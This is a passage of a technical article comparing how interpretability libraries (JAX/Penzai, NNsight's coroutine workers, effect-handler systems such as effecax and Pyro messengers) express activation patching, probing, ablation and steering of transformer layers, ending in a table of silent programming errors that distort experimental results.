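def score(m):
    h = embed(base)
    for i, layer in enumerate(layers):
        h = h + layer.attn(layer.norm1(h))
        out = layer.mlp(layer.norm2(h))
        h = h + out + m[i] * (saved[i] - out)
    return logit_difference(unembed(final_norm(h)))

n = len(layers)
patched  = jax.jit(jax.vmap(score))(jnp.eye(n))
estimate = jax.grad(score)(jnp.zeros(n))
```

If `m[i]` is 0, layer $i$ runs normally, and if `m[i]` is 1, the saved output replaces the layer's output. Each row of the identity matrix `jnp.eye(n)` patches one layer. `vmap` runs all the rows as a batch, so a single call returns the scores for all $n$ patches. In Penzai, an inserted layer could do the switching, with `m` passed as a side input.

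The gradient at $m = 0$ is

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{score}}{\partial m_i} = g_i \cdot (\text{saved}_i - \text{out}_i),$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient with respect to layer $i$'s MLP output. This is the attribution patching estimate, which the researcher thus gets for every layer without writing any further intervention code.

In the earlier system that multiplies two copies of its input, an input of 3 and changes of 1 and 2 give the score $(3 + m_1)(3 + 2m_2)$. The unpatched score is 9, and patching each copy separately gives 12 and 15. The gradient is $(3, 6)$, which matches these separate effects. Differentiating twice with `jax.hessian` gives a mixed derivative of 2, which equals the interaction that the gradient does not include. In a real network, second derivatives would only approximate the interactions between patches.

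Batching makes better use of the hardware but doesn't reduce the total computation. About half of that computation is redundant, because each run repeats the layers before its patch. With 32 layers, the model also holds activations for 32 runs in memory at once, and a researcher who runs out of memory has to split the batch.

Penzai includes a version of this for patching between prompts. It runs the prompts side by side along an axis called "worlds", and an inserted layer copies an activation from one world to another within the same forward pass. Johnson combines this patching with a layer that replaces an MLP block with a linear approximation, which `jax.jvp` computes from the block's derivative. This would be awkward with a hook, since the replacement has to differentiate the original block as well as run it.

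### Task 3: generation resists tracing

Steering only the first of two prompts is easy to write as an array operation:

```python
strength = jnp.array([1., 0.])
def steer(h, at):
    return h.at[jnp.arange(2), at].add(strength[:, None] * v)
```

During prefill, `at` holds the position of each prompt's last real token, so padding can be on either side. During decode, `at` is 0 because the array has only one position. The second prompt receives a vector of zeros. Penzai's layers can receive token positions as side inputs, which PyTorch doesn't pass to hooks.

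The generation loop is harder because it should stop when both texts have ended, which depends on the generated tokens. In eager code, `while not done.all()` works. Under `jax.jit`, it raises a `TracerBoolConversionError`, just as an `if` on a traced value does. A `for` loop with a fixed number of steps works, but JAX's *Control flow and logical operators with JIT* explains that tracing unrolls it. If a 32-layer model generated 200 tokens, the recorded program would contain 6,400 copies of a layer.

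JAX provides `lax.while_loop` for such cases. The programmer supplies the condition and the loop body as functions that pass all changing values along explicitly:

```python
def unfinished(state):
    step, tokens, cache, done = state
    return (step < max_new) & ~done.all()

def decode(state):
    step, tokens, cache, done = state
    logits, cache = steered_step(tokens[:, step - 1], cache)
    new = jnp.where(done, pad, logits.argmax(-1))
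    return step + 1, tokens.at[:, step].set(new), cache, done | (new == eos)

result = lax.while_loop(unfinished, decode, start)
```

Here `steered_step` is a decode pass that calls `steer` at layer 12, and `start` holds the state after the steered prefill, including the first new token. The program passes task 3, but the programmer had to rewrite the generation code. Every array in the state must also keep its shape, so the cache can't grow with the text and needs room for the longest permitted output from the beginning.

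Alternatively, the researcher can compile only the decode step and leave the loop in Python. The `while` condition then works, because `done` has a concrete value between steps. The cache still needs a fixed size, since JAX would otherwise recompile the step for each new length.

graphpatch takes a different route through the task. Its `generate` method runs without a key-value cache, so patching only the newest position isn't enough, as with hooks. With padding on the left, the patch has to cover the first prompt's row from its last prompt token to the end of the text. This gives the intended result, but recomputing the whole text for every token makes long outputs slow.

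In JAX, researchers can use `lax.cond` to skip a slow intervention when it isn't needed, because it traces both branches but runs only one. The condition must be a single true or false value. If researchers use `vmap` to decide separately for each prompt, JAX computes both branches and selects between the results, so the intervention runs for every prompt.

`lax.while_loop` supports only forward-mode differentiation, which computes derivatives for one input direction at a time. Training a steering vector with thousands of entries requires reverse mode, as in `jax.grad`. `lax.scan` supports reverse mode but runs for a fixed number of steps. A probe inside either loop can't append its readings to a Python list. `scan` can return one reading per step as an extra output, but with `while_loop` the programmer has to reserve an array for the readings and add it to the loop state.

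## Coroutines that wait for the model

A coroutine is code that can suspend itself, wait for a value and continue where it stopped. An intervention written as a coroutine runs alongside the forward pass and receives real activations, so it can branch on them or loop over them in ordinary Python.

### A generator that asks for a site

Python's simplest coroutines are generators. When a generator reaches `yield`, it hands a value to its caller and pauses. The caller resumes it with `send(x)`, and `x` becomes the result of the `yield` expression. This generator steers at layer 12:

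```python
def steer():
    h = yield "layers.12"   # name a site, receive its activation
    yield h + 2 * d         # hand back a replacement
```

A short runtime connects it to a PyTorch model:

```python
def run(model, program, tokens):
    def wait_for(site):
        def hook(module, args, h):
            handle.remove()
            replacement = program.send(h)
            following = next(program, None)
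            if following is not None:
                wait_for(following)
            return replacement
        handle = model.get_submodule(site).register_forward_hook(hook)
    wait_for(next(program))
    return model(tokens)
```

The call `run(model, steer(), tokens)` goes through these steps:

1. `next` starts the generator, which runs to its first `yield` and hands over the name of the site.
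2. The runtime attaches a hook to that module and starts the model.
3. When the model reaches the layer, the hook removes itself and sends the activation to the generator, which computes the sum and pauses again.
4. The hook resumes the generator once more to get the name of the next site, if there is one. It then returns the replacement to the model.

For task 1, the ablation, the probe and the steering are consecutive lines between the two `yield`s and run in that order. For task 2, the decision made at layer 12 stays in a local variable until layer 15, whereas the version with hooks needed a shared dictionary. Each experiment creates a new generator, so an old decision cannot carry over. However, the minimal runtime above leaves the waiting hook attached if the model fails before reaching the site.

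A generator can pause only in its own body, so a helper function that needs an activation must itself be a generator, and its caller has to use `yield from`. A thread can pause anywhere, even inside nested calls. If only one thread runs at a time and each gives up control only when it waits for something, threads behave like coroutines. The developers of greenlet, a Python coroutine library, liken its coroutines to "cooperatively scheduled threads".

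### NNsight's workers

NNsight moved to this design in 2025. Version 0.4, which NDIF announced on February 3, already accepted `if` statements and `for` loops inside a trace. On June 20 the team prereleased version 0.5, which dropped the proxies and let researchers run any Python code inside a trace.

The code in a trace block therefore now runs in a worker thread instead of adding nodes to an intervention graph. According to NDIF's *NNsight AI Agent Guide*, a manual for AI coding agents, NNsight reads the block's source code, compiles it and leaves the block without executing it in place. When the compiled code accesses `.output`, the worker waits until a PyTorch hook supplies the activation. The model then waits until the worker requests something else or finishes. Only the model or a single worker runs at any moment, so two pieces of code cannot change an activation simultaneously.

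The worker and the model exchange six kinds of message:

| In the worker | Message | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `h = layer.output` | Value | The worker blocks until the model has computed the output |
| `layer.output = h` | Swap | The model continues with `h` |
| `layer.skip(h)` | Skip | The model uses `h` as the output and does not run the layer |
| `barrier()` | Barrier | The worker blocks until the other workers have reached the barrier too |
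| The last line finishes | End | The model completes the pass without this worker |
| An error occurs | Exception | NNsight raises the error in the user's program |

An in-place write such as `layer.output[:] = 0` needs no swap, because it changes the array that the model already holds. To keep the original value, the researcher has to copy it with `.clone()` before the write.

Skipping lets a researcher ablate an MLP block without computing it, which a forward hook cannot do. NNsight's `.source` feature can also rewrite a module's `forward` method so that a worker can wait for individual function calls inside it. This exposes some of the local values that ordinary hooks miss, but the researcher still has to pick the right one. For example, NDIF's guide saves attention weights by taking item 0 of a call's result, but elsewhere it lists the attention output as item 0 of the same call and the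 weights as item 1.

NNsight's documentation for version 0.6.2 describes "thread-based synchronization". The documentation for version 0.8.4 describes code that runs interleaved with the forward pass and does not mention threads, so it is unclear whether the current release still uses them. The programming model is that of a coroutine in both cases.

### Task 2 with an ordinary `if`

Conditional steering can now contain a real branch:

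```python
with model.trace(prompts):
    h = model.model.layers[12].output
    on = torch.cosine_similarity(h, c, dim=-1) > 0.5
    if on.any():
        for i in range(15, 24):
            model.model.layers[i].output[on] += r
    logits = model.output.logits.save()
```

When Python reaches the `if`, the model has computed layer 12 and `on` contains actual true and false values. If no token matches, the worker skips the loop and the model runs layers 15 to 23 without interruption. The recorded version of this task had to perform all nine additions every time.

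An `if` makes one decision for the whole batch, but the task requires one for every token. The code passes because it also uses `on` to select the positions that receive the vector. Adding `r` to the whole output inside the `if` would steer every token if any token matched. If another intervention changes layer 12, the user can place it before or after the comparison. On a GPU, the branch also slows execution somewhat because Python has to wait for the result of the comparison before continuing.

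Code written for older releases often contains `.output[0]`, because layers such as GPT-2's returned a tuple with the residual stream as its first item. In the examples for NNsight 0.8.4, the output of a GPT-2 layer is a plain array, and `[0]` selects the first prompt in the batch. The old line `output[0][:] = 0` then zeroes the layer's output for only the first prompt, without raising an error.

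### Sites in the order of computation

A worker can wait only for something that has not happened yet. This block fails:

```python
with model.trace(prompt):
    late = model.model.layers[2].output.save()
    early = model.model.layers[1].output.save()
```

By the time the worker requests layer 1, the model has already run it. NDIF's *NNsight Best Practices* lists the same case as an error. The NNsight documentation warns in several places that an out-of-order request causes a deadlock, but the troubleshooting table for version 0.6.2 lists an `OutOfOrderError`, which is much easier to deal with. Out-of-order reads are not a problem for a recorded graph, because the runtime has the full list of requested sites before the model starts.

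The small generator runtime has no such check. It would attach a hook to layer 1 too late. With a single forward pass, it would then return normally with the experiment unfinished. During generation, the hook would fire in the next decode pass and deliver the activation of a different token.

The rule prevents loops. A program that tries to write a value from layer 20 into layer 12 of the same pass fails because it requests layer 12 after that layer has run. The runtime therefore does not have to search a graph for cycles.

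Gradients have to be requested in reverse order, because the backward pass starts at the output. In attribution patching, a worker that has read layers 5 and 10 has to request the gradient at layer 10 first. NNsight handles the backward pass in a separate block, `with loss.backward():`, where only gradients are accessible, so the researcher has to read the activations before opening it.

Following the order of computation also makes it easy to stop early. If an experiment needs nothing beyond layer 5, `tracer.stop()` ends the pass there. NDIF says this is often two to five times faster for large models, though the speed-up depends on how many layers are skipped.

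### Separate workers for separate prompts

Within a trace, each `invoke` block has its own prompt and its own worker. NNsight joins the prompts into one batch and runs a single forward pass, while each worker sees only its own rows. Activation patching between two prompts then looks like this:

```python
with model.trace() as tracer:
    barrier = tracer.barrier(2)
    with tracer.invoke("The Louvre is in"):
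        saved = model.model.layers[5].output[:, -1]
        barrier()
    with tracer.invoke("The Colosseum is in"):
        barrier()
        model.model.layers[5].output[:, -1] = saved
        logits = model.output.logits.save()
```

The first worker requests layer 5 and blocks. The second starts, reaches the barrier and also blocks. The model then runs both prompts up to layer 5, where the first worker saves its activation and reaches the barrier. Both workers have now reached it, so the second continues and overwrites its own row at layer 5 before the model moves on to layer 6.

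Without the barrier, the second worker would try to use `saved` while the first was still waiting for layer 5, and Python would raise a `NameError`. The documentation is inconsistent about whether a barrier is needed, so including one is safer. An example for NNsight 0.6.2 copies embeddings from one prompt to another without a barrier, with a comment that the second worker runs after the first has finished. That cannot be literally true in a single pass, because the first worker also reads the final scores, which the model computes long after the embedding step.

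The barrier marks where one run depends on another. Steering code for the Colosseum prompt belongs in the second block, where it cannot affect the Louvre activations. This separation prevents the mistake that turned $(3, 6)$ into $(5, 6)$ in the section on composition. As with Penzai's "worlds", patching takes one pass instead of two. In principle, even the four runs of path patching could share one pass, since each saved value goes to the same site in another run, but the workers would have to synchronise at the sender, at every frozen component and at the receiver.

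An `invoke` without a prompt creates a worker that has access to the whole batch. Several of these workers can request the same module, and NNsight runs them in the order the code defines them. For task 1, one block can therefore ablate and the next can steer, and swapping the blocks reverses the order. A second such worker can also get around the order rule by waiting for layer 1 while the first waits for layer 2. But these workers share the same rows, so their writes combine. To compare two interventions, a researcher has to give each one its own copy of the prompt.

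Sharing variables between workers slows NNsight down. The notes for version 0.5.13 in NDIF's *Releases* (2026) recommend that most users turn sharing off with the `CROSS_INVOKER` setting. With sharing off, the patching example fails even with the barrier, because the second worker can't access `saved`.

### Loops over generated tokens

During generation, `tracer.iter` steps through the forward passes. Task 3, which steers only the first of two prompts, combines it with separate workers:

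```python
with model.generate(max_new_tokens=20) as tracer:
    with tracer.invoke(first):
        for step in tracer.iter[:]:
            model.model.layers[12].output[:, -1] += v
    with tracer.invoke(second):
        pass
    with tracer.invoke():
        ids = tracer.result.save()
```

The loop begins with the prefill pass, so the vector also affects the first new token. The first prompt's worker can't access the second prompt's rows, and an extra axis or a wrong batch index can't redirect the steering the way it did with `steer_first`. As with hooks, position `-1` is correct only with left padding.

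The unbounded range `[:]` makes the third block necessary. After the last token, the first worker still waits for another pass, but the model has finished, so NNsight issues a warning and never runs the lines after the loop. If `ids` were defined there, using it later would raise a `NameError`. If an earlier notebook cell had already defined `ids`, the program would instead continue with the old result.

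The documentation for NNsight 0.8.4 recommends a bounded range such as `tracer.iter[:5]`, which lets the worker leave the loop if the model takes that many steps. If the text ends sooner, the worker again waits for a pass that never happens, so reading the result in a separate worker is more robust.

### Checking, debugging and remote execution

A recorded graph lists every operation before the model runs. With a coroutine, the next site can depend on the activation at the previous one, so no tool can always list an experiment's reads and writes in advance. NNsight still offers `model.scan`, which runs the block on fake tensors. In NDIF's example, a write to position 10 fails in the scan if the text is too short. However, the scan cannot evaluate `on.any()` in task 2 without real values. Even a successful scan covers only the branch that the code takes.

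Debugging is easier than with a graph. A print statement shows the actual activation, and an error occurs in the line that performs the faulty operation. Because that line runs in compiled code in a worker, NNsight reconstructs the error report to give the original file and line number. It also preserves the error's type, so a researcher can catch an `IndexError` from a trace in the usual way.

The argument `remote=True` still sends an experiment to NDIF, and the output of print statements comes back as log messages. A session can bundle several traces into one request, which waits in the queue only once. One easily missed difference from local execution is that a list created outside the trace stays empty on the researcher's computer, even if the code appends activations to it. The code has to create and save the list inside the trace.

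With this change, NNsight also loses the safety advantage that the intervention graph had on a shared server. A trace can now contain any Python code, so a list of permitted tensor operations no longer protects the server. The server has to restrict the code's access to files, memory and other users' data in some other way.

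## Effect handlers

An effect handler receives an activation together with the rest of the computation, packaged as a function that the handler can call once, several times or not at all. A coroutine can also wait for an activation and replace it, but the runtime controls the rest of the forward pass.

### Operations, handlers and resumptions

In programming-language theory, an effect is anything a program does besides computing a value from its inputs, such as raising an exception, changing a variable or printing text. When a program raises an exception, the nearest enclosing exception handler runs other code instead, and the interrupted code never continues. Plotkin and Pretnar (2013), in *Handling Algebraic Effects*, extended this mechanism to other effects by letting the handler continue the interrupted program. They use three concepts:

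- An operation is a named request with an argument. The program performs it and waits for an answer.
- A handler has a clause for each operation it catches. The clause is code that runs in place of the operation.
- The resumption is the rest of the program after the operation. Plotkin and Pretnar call it the continuation and write it as $k$. Calling $k(w)$ continues the program with $w$ as the answer.

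The effects are called "algebraic" because equations describe how their operations behave. For example, reading a variable just after writing 5 to it gives 5.

In one example, a program reads a stored number twice and adds the results. The handler returns 20 for every read, whatever the stored number is. The sum is 40, and a last step adds 2 to give 42. Replacing an activation with a constant works the same way.

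Kammar and Pretnar (2016), in *No value restriction is needed for algebraic effects and handlers*, give the evaluation rules for a small language with handlers. The central one is

$$\textbf{with } H \textbf{ handle } \mathrm{op}(v;\, y.\,c) \;\longrightarrow\; c_{\mathrm{op}}\big[\, x := v,\;\; k := (y \mapsto \textbf{with } H \textbf{ handle } c) \,\big].$$

Here $\mathrm{op}(v;\, y.\,c)$ is a program that performs the operation with argument $v$ and then continues as $c$, with the answer in $y$. The rule replaces this program with the handler's clause $c_{\mathrm{op}}$, in which $x$ stands for the argument and $k$ for the resumption.

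The resumption runs $c$ under the same handler $H$, so one handler can catch operations at many layers during a run. The clause runs outside $H$, so any operation it performs goes to the next enclosing handler. If a handler has no clause for an operation, the operation passes outwards until another handler catches it. If none does, the program gets stuck.

### Interventions as handlers

To use handlers for interventions, the model performs an operation `site(name, value)` at each site and continues with the answer:

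```python
def forward(tokens):
    h = embed(tokens)
    for i, layer in enumerate(layers, start=1):
        h = h + layer.attn(layer.norm1(h))
        h = h + layer.mlp(layer.norm2(h))
        h = site(i, h)
    return unembed(final_norm(h))
```

The basic interventions are then one-line clauses, written here in pseudocode:

```text
probe:   site(12, h), k  ->  record(h · d); k(h)
ablate:  site(12, h), k  ->  k(0)
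steer:   site(12, h), k  ->  k(h + 2d)
stop:    site(12, h), k  ->  h
```

The first three resume the model with the same value, zero and a shifted value, respectively. The last one never resumes it, so layers 13 and above do not run and the whole call returns the activation at layer 12. At all other sites, an outermost default handler resumes the model with the value the site supplied.

Each clause works on its own, but they don't combine. If `ablate` is nested inside `probe`, it catches the operation and resumes the model directly. The operation never reaches `probe`, which records nothing and raises no error. To let outer handlers take part, a clause has to perform the operation again with its new value and pass the answer to `k`. Task 1, which ablates $d$, reads the component along $d$ and then adds $2d$, becomes:

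```text
ablate:   site(12, h), k  ->  k(site(12, h - (h · d) d))
probe:    site(12, h), k  ->  record(h · d); k(site(12, h))
steer:    site(12, h), k  ->  k(site(12, h + 2d))
default:  site(i, h),  k  ->  k(h)

with default:
    with steer:
        with probe:
            with ablate:
                forward(tokens)
```

With the usual activation $(3, 4)$ and $d = (1, 0)$, the program runs as follows:

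1. The model performs `site` with $(3, 4)$. The innermost handler, `ablate`, catches it and performs `site` again with $(0, 4)$.
2. The second operation comes from a clause, so it goes to the next handler out. `probe` records 0 and passes $(0, 4)$ on.
3. `steer` catches the operation and performs it with $(2, 4)$.
4. `default` answers with $(2, 4)$. The other clauses pass this answer to their own resumptions, and layer 13 receives $(2, 4)$.

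Swapping the lines `with steer` and `with ablate` makes the probe record 5 and sends $(0, 4)$ to layer 13. Moving `with probe` to the innermost or outermost position below `default` gives the other readings. The nesting therefore fixes the order regardless of which library defined each handler, and the design passes the task.

The nesting has this meaning only if all clauses follow the same convention. A clause could instead pass the old value to the outer handlers first and then change the value they return, as in `k(f(site(12, h)))`, so that the outer handlers act before the inner one. If `ablate` is written this way and `steer` is unchanged, the same nesting gives $(0, 4)$ instead of $(2, 4)$. A library therefore has to choose one convention and enforce it.

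Nesting can also isolate a run from the caller's handlers. If a helper function called inside `with steer` runs the model, that run is steered, as it would be with hooks. But the helper can wrap its run in another copy of `default`. This copy is the innermost handler, so it handles the operation at every site and no operation reaches the caller's handlers.

For task 2, the conditional steering, the handler needs memory. Kammar and Pretnar show how a handler can carry a parameter from one operation to the next. A clause receives the current parameter and passes the new one to `k` along with the answer:

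```text
site(12, h), on, k  ->  k(cosine(h, c) > 0.5, h)
site(i, h),  on, k  ->  k(on, h + on * r)     for i = 15 to 23
```

The parameter `on` has one entry per token and starts as false in every run, so no decision from an earlier experiment can carry over. Steering one of two prompts (Task 3) is no easier than with hooks, because the clause receives an array without information about padding. The model would have to pass the token positions to `site` as another argument.

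### Hooks and coroutines in handler terms

A PyTorch forward hook is a handler clause of the form `k(f(h))`, which resumes exactly once, as its last step. Researchers call such handlers tail-resumptive. A hook can't run the rest of the model twice or do anything after the rest has finished, and it can skip the rest only by raising an exception.

The coroutine runtime from the previous section also resumes the model once, but its clause, `k(program.send(h))`, passes the activation to suspended user code. NNsight's workers do the same by passing messages. Python can't copy a suspended generator or thread, so neither design can return to layer 12 and continue from there a second time.

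A clause can also resume once and then do more work. Sanada, Hoshino and colleagues (2026), in *Programming Backpropagation with Reverse Handlers for Arrows*, use this to train networks. In their language, each layer of a network is an operation without a fixed meaning. One handler supplies inference: it fetches the layer's weight matrix $w$, multiplies it by the input $x$ and resumes with the product. Another supplies training. With the learning rate already included in the gradient, its clause is

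$$y \leftarrow k(w x), \qquad w \leftarrow w - y\,x^\top, \qquad \text{return } w^\top y.$$

The resumption runs all later layers and returns the gradient $y$. The clause then updates its own weights and passes $w^\top y$ to the layer before it. PyTorch needs a forward hook and a backward hook to intervene on both halves of this process.

The clause needs a new kind of handler because ordinary typed handlers require the resumption and the clause to return the same type, and the gradients at two layers can have different lengths. Sanada and colleagues therefore split each clause into a forward and a backward part, which limits each clause to one resumption. They change the backward part for quantisation-aware training, where the forward pass rounds numbers and the backward pass uses a substitute gradient.

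Treating a whole layer as an operation can also avoid unnecessary computation. With `site`, the model computes the value before the handler runs. If the model instead performs an operation that takes the layer's input, a zero-ablation handler can return zeros without computing the layer.

### Running the rest of the model several times

Plotkin and Pretnar allow a clause to use its resumption any number of times. Their example is an operation `choose`, with two possible answers. The handler resumes the program with the first answer, resumes it again with the second, and joins the two lists of results. Activation patching can use the same technique to try many replacements at one site:

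```text
site(24, h), k  ->  [k(p) for p in patches]
```

Suppose the model has 32 layers and the researcher tries 100 patches at the output of the 24th. Full runs evaluate $100 \times 32 = 3{,}200$ layers. With a shared prefix, the first 24 layers run once and only the last 8 run for each patch, which makes $24 + 100 \times 8 = 824$. In general, $n$ patches after layer $\ell$ of $L$ cost

$$\ell + n(L - \ell) \quad \text{instead of} \quad nL.$$

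The saving depends mostly on the position of the site. After layer 2, the same 100 patches would still take 3,002 layer evaluations.

For a sweep with one patch per layer, the handler resumes twice at every site, once with the patch and once without. The resumed run is under the same handler, so without further state a patched run splits again at every later layer, and 32 layers yield $2^{32}$ runs, over four billion. A handler parameter that records whether the run already contains a patch prevents this. The sweep then takes 32 layer evaluations for the unpatched run and $31 + 30 + \dots + 0 = 496$ for the patched ones. The total of 528 is half of the 1,056 that 33 full runs would take.

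Resuming a computation several times is safe only if the runs don't share mutable state. If the layers above the site append to a key-value cache in place, the first run's entries are still in the cache during the second. A programmer can also avoid rerunning the earlier layers without handlers, by splitting the `forward` function at layer 24 by hand and calling the second half 100 times. Handlers allow this at any site without a separate version of the model for each one.

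### Messengers in Pyro and NumPyro

Effect handlers have been in practical use for years in probabilistic programming, where a program describes a statistical model and an algorithm infers the unknown quantities from data. Pyro is such a library for PyTorch, and NumPyro is its counterpart for JAX. A model calls `sample("slope", Normal(0, 5))` wherever it needs a random variable, which makes `sample` an operation and "slope" the name of a site. The guide by NumPyro describes what happens next:

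1. `sample` creates a message, a dictionary with the site's name, its distribution and an empty value.
2. The message passes through a stack of handlers, called messengers, from the innermost to the outermost. Each can change it.
3. If the value is still empty, NumPyro draws one from the distribution.
4. The messengers can then record or change the result, this time from the outermost to the innermost.

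A demonstration in the guide applies two messengers to one site. `substitute` sets the slope to 10, and `condition` sets it to 3 and marks it as observed data. The slope is 3.0 when `condition` is the outer messenger and 10.0 when `substitute` is. The site is marked as observed in both cases, because `substitute` does not remove the mark made by `condition`. With `substitute` outside, the inference algorithm therefore treats a slope of 10 as observed, although `substitute` alone would not mark it that way.

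NumPyro also has a messenger for causal interventions, `do`. In the guide's example, $z$ is drawn around an input of 1 and $y$ around $z$. An ordinary run gives $z = -1.442$ and $y = -2.071$. After `do` sets $z$ to 5, $y$ is 4.371, but the recorded value of $z$ is still $-1.442$ because NumPyro deliberately keeps the value $z$ would have had without the intervention. A researcher who expects the record to contain the value the rest of the model used would read the wrong number, just as with a misplaced probe in task 1.

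The `block` messenger serves the same purpose as the extra `default` handler in the previous example. According to NumPyro's *Effect Handlers*, it hides chosen sites from other handlers on the stack.

Messengers are less general than Plotkin and Pretnar's handlers because they receive a message but no resumption. Like hooks, they can change a value but can't run the rest of the program several times. They also depend on shared state. CausalAI's *Poutine*, a translated copy of the guide to Pyro's handler library, describes them as stateful objects on a global stack. The global stack works well in ordinary Python but causes problems when JAX traces a loop or a conditional.

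### Handlers compiled into plain JAX

A jaxpr, the recorded program that JAX compiles, has no call stack and can't store functions as values. Most implementations of effect handlers need one or the other to hold the resumption. Ebresafe and colleagues solve this with a library called effecax, which removes all handlers before JAX compiles the program:

1. The programmer declares an operation with the shape and type of its answer, and calls it like any function. JAX traces the program into an extended jaxpr that still contains the operations and handlers.
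2. A translation goes through the extended jaxpr. It keeps a list of the active handlers, their parameters and the code that remains to be run. It copies array operations unchanged.
3. When it comes to an operation, it finds the matching clause and inserts the clause's code. Wherever the clause resumes, it inserts the translated rest of the program.
4. The output is an ordinary jaxpr, so `jax.grad`, `jax.vmap` and the compiler need no changes.

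In one example, a function tries to divide 42 by 0 and performs a `throw` operation, and the handler resumes with 0. The translated program still checks the divisor, but the branch for a zero divisor returns 0 directly. The same translation would reduce a steering handler at layer 12 to an addition.

A clause that resumes several times creates several copies of the remaining code. The handler for 100 patches would therefore produce a program with 824 layers, which could take a very long time to compile even though it saves work when it runs.

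Inserting a handler's clause where its operation is performed can silently change which handler catches the operations inside that clause. Suppose an outer handler steers at `site`, a middle one handles `report` by performing `site`, and an inner one ablates at `site`. When the model performs `report`, the outer handler should catch the resulting `site`. If the compiler pasted the middle handler's clause into the model's code, the inner handler would catch `site` instead, and the program would ablate rather than steer. Ebresafe and colleagues avoid this by translating each clause using only the handlers outside the one it belongs to.

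They also prove that the translation is correct, with proofs checked in the Lean 4 proof assistant. Well-typed programs remain well-typed after translation, and if the original program returns a value, the translated program returns the same value. The translation leaves programs without handlers unchanged. These theorems cover a core subset of jaxpr and a mathematical definition of the translation. effecax's Python code is a separate implementation that could still contain bugs. The type system also doesn't track which operations a program performs, so it accepts programs with an operation that no handler catches.

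### Loops

For each operation, the translation needs the code that remains to be run. If a `while` loop contains the operation and the handler is outside the loop, that code includes all later iterations, so the translation would keep inserting the loop into itself and never finish. Ebresafe and colleagues therefore allow only two kinds of handler around such a loop.

Tail-resumptive handlers work because the translation can put the clause into the loop body. The handler's parameter becomes part of the loop's state, so the handler can still keep a running total or a decision. For a handler that never resumes, the loop stores the operation and its argument, sets a flag and ends at the next check of its condition. The program then performs the operation again after the loop. JAX's own tool for errors in compiled code, `checkify`, has to complete all iterations before it checks for an error.

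effecax rejects a handler that resumes several times across a `while` loop. Supporting it would require storing the state of unfinished iterations, and the compiler must know the memory needed in advance. Loops with a fixed number of steps can avoid the problem by unrolling, at the cost of a longer program.

For a transformer, the consequences depend on how the code repeats the layers. A Python `for` loop works because tracing already unrolls it. Many JAX models instead use `lax.scan`, which keeps the compiled program short by storing the code for one layer and running it with each layer's weights. Probing, ablation and steering are tail-resumptive, so they work inside `scan`. The handler clause has to check the layer number, as in `k(h + (i == 12) * v)`, because all layers share the same code. Trying 100 patches at layer 24 requires multiple resumptions, so the researcher has to unroll the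 layers first, which makes the compiled program longer.

The same restriction applies to text generation in `lax.while_loop`. A handler around the whole loop can steer every new token, but it can't split the text into ten continuations at some token. A handler inside the loop body, around a single decode pass, can resume any number of times because each resumption ends with that pass.

### Tests on solvers and probabilistic programs

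Ebresafe and colleagues tested effecax on differential equation solvers and probabilistic programs. They did not test it on transformers or on interventions.

The developers of effecax first tested it by rewriting the main loop of Diffrax, a JAX library for differential equations. The original loop passes a record of 20 variables from step to step, including the current time, the step size, statistics, a progress meter and an error flag. In the new version, separate handlers manage these concerns, and a failed step performs an operation that ends the loop. The new code is about 22% shorter, and its running time was close to the original's on the benchmarks, including a system with only two variables, where any overhead per step should be easy to notice. Shorter code is a modest benefit, and because the developers wrote the new version themselves, the test doesn't show how other programmers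 would fare.

The second test compared effecax with NumPyro, with Oryx (the JAX library that contains harvest) and with code written by hand. Each version computed the probability density of a statistical model 100,000 times during inference on an Nvidia A100 GPU. All times are in seconds:

| Model | By hand | effecax | Oryx | NumPyro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test of a proportion | 10.25 | 17.78 | 11.56 | 17.73 |
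| Stochastic volatility | 1.75 | 1.36 | 2.72 | 1.99 |
| Bayesian neural network | 8.97 | 11.52 | 9.11 | 8.99 |
| Hidden Markov model | 9,365 | 9,526 | 9,423 | 9,434 |
| Hierarchical regression | 6.66 | 6.67 | 6.65 | 7.29 |
| Gaussian process | 5.24 | 4.20 | 5.23 | 4.93 |

The effecax library matches the speed of the handwritten code within a few percent on only two of the six models, the hidden Markov model and the hierarchical regression, although Ebresafe and colleagues conclude that the three libraries do so in most cases. It was 73% slower on the test of a proportion and 28% slower on the neural network, but 20 to 22% faster on the other two. Removing the handlers before compilation evidently doesn't guarantee the same speed as handwritten code. Effecax had the shortest compile time of the three libraries on half of the models.

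The clearest advantage of effecax was in programs with loops and conditionals. NumPyro's messengers work outside JAX's tracing, so users have to replace JAX's `scan` and `cond` with NumPyro's own versions, and there is no version of `while`. Ebresafe and colleagues found two realistic models that these versions can't express:

- One has a `scan` inside another `scan`, with random variables in both. NumPyro raises an error, and Oryx also rejects it.
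- The other switches between two regimes with a `cond`. It draws a variable from a Student-t distribution in turbulent periods and from a normal distribution in calm ones. NumPyro rejects it because both branches must use the same class of distribution. Oryx accepts it but leaves the variable out of the density.

effecax handled both models correctly with JAX's standard `scan` and `cond`. Oryx's result in the second case is the failure of harvest mentioned earlier. It raises no error, so the inference algorithm works with the density of a different model. A researcher who used harvest to save activations from a network with conditional layers should check that every expected site is in the result.

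### Handlers in interpretability software

As of December 2026, there appears to be no interpretability library built on effect handlers. The closest candidates are general tools. The research organisation Basis (2025) publishes effectful, a Python library with modules for PyTorch, JAX, Pyro and NumPyro but none for reading or changing a model's activations. Programmers install its handlers with a `with` block, as in the pseudocode above. Its known applications are outside interpretability; Basis' *Handlers* documents the handlers' use in dynestyx, a library which simulates trajectories and infers their parameters. Basis also develops ChiRho, which extends Pyro for causal reasoning, but ChiRho's interventions apply to the variables of a statistical model, not to the layers of a transformer.

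Oryx has a handler module separate from harvest. According to TensorFlow's documentation, the module's main function takes a dictionary that maps JAX's basic operations to handler functions. In principle, a researcher could use it to intercept every matrix multiplication in a model whose author marked no sites. The handler would then need a way to identify which multiplications belong to layer 12.

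In PyTorch, TransformerLens already provides the sites, since each `HookPoint` could perform `site(name, value)` without any further change to the model's code. Tail-resumptive handlers would need little more than a stack like Pyro's. Resuming several times is harder because ordinary Python can't copy a running forward pass, so the library would have to save the state at the site and restart the model from there.

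## Programming errors that change experimental results

A programming error in an intervention makes the computation differ from the experiment that the researcher describes. Most of these errors are silent, because a network accepts any array of the right shape and returns plausible probabilities for it. Seven kinds recur across the designs:

| Error | Typical cause | Error message? | What helps |
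|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover state | An intervention stays on the model after its run | No | Functional transformations, which leave the original model unchanged |
| Wrong site | The code uses the array before a normalisation step instead of the one after it | No, the shapes match | Uniform names for sites |
| Wrong order | Two writes at one site run in the opposite order | No | A visible order, as in a list or nested handlers |
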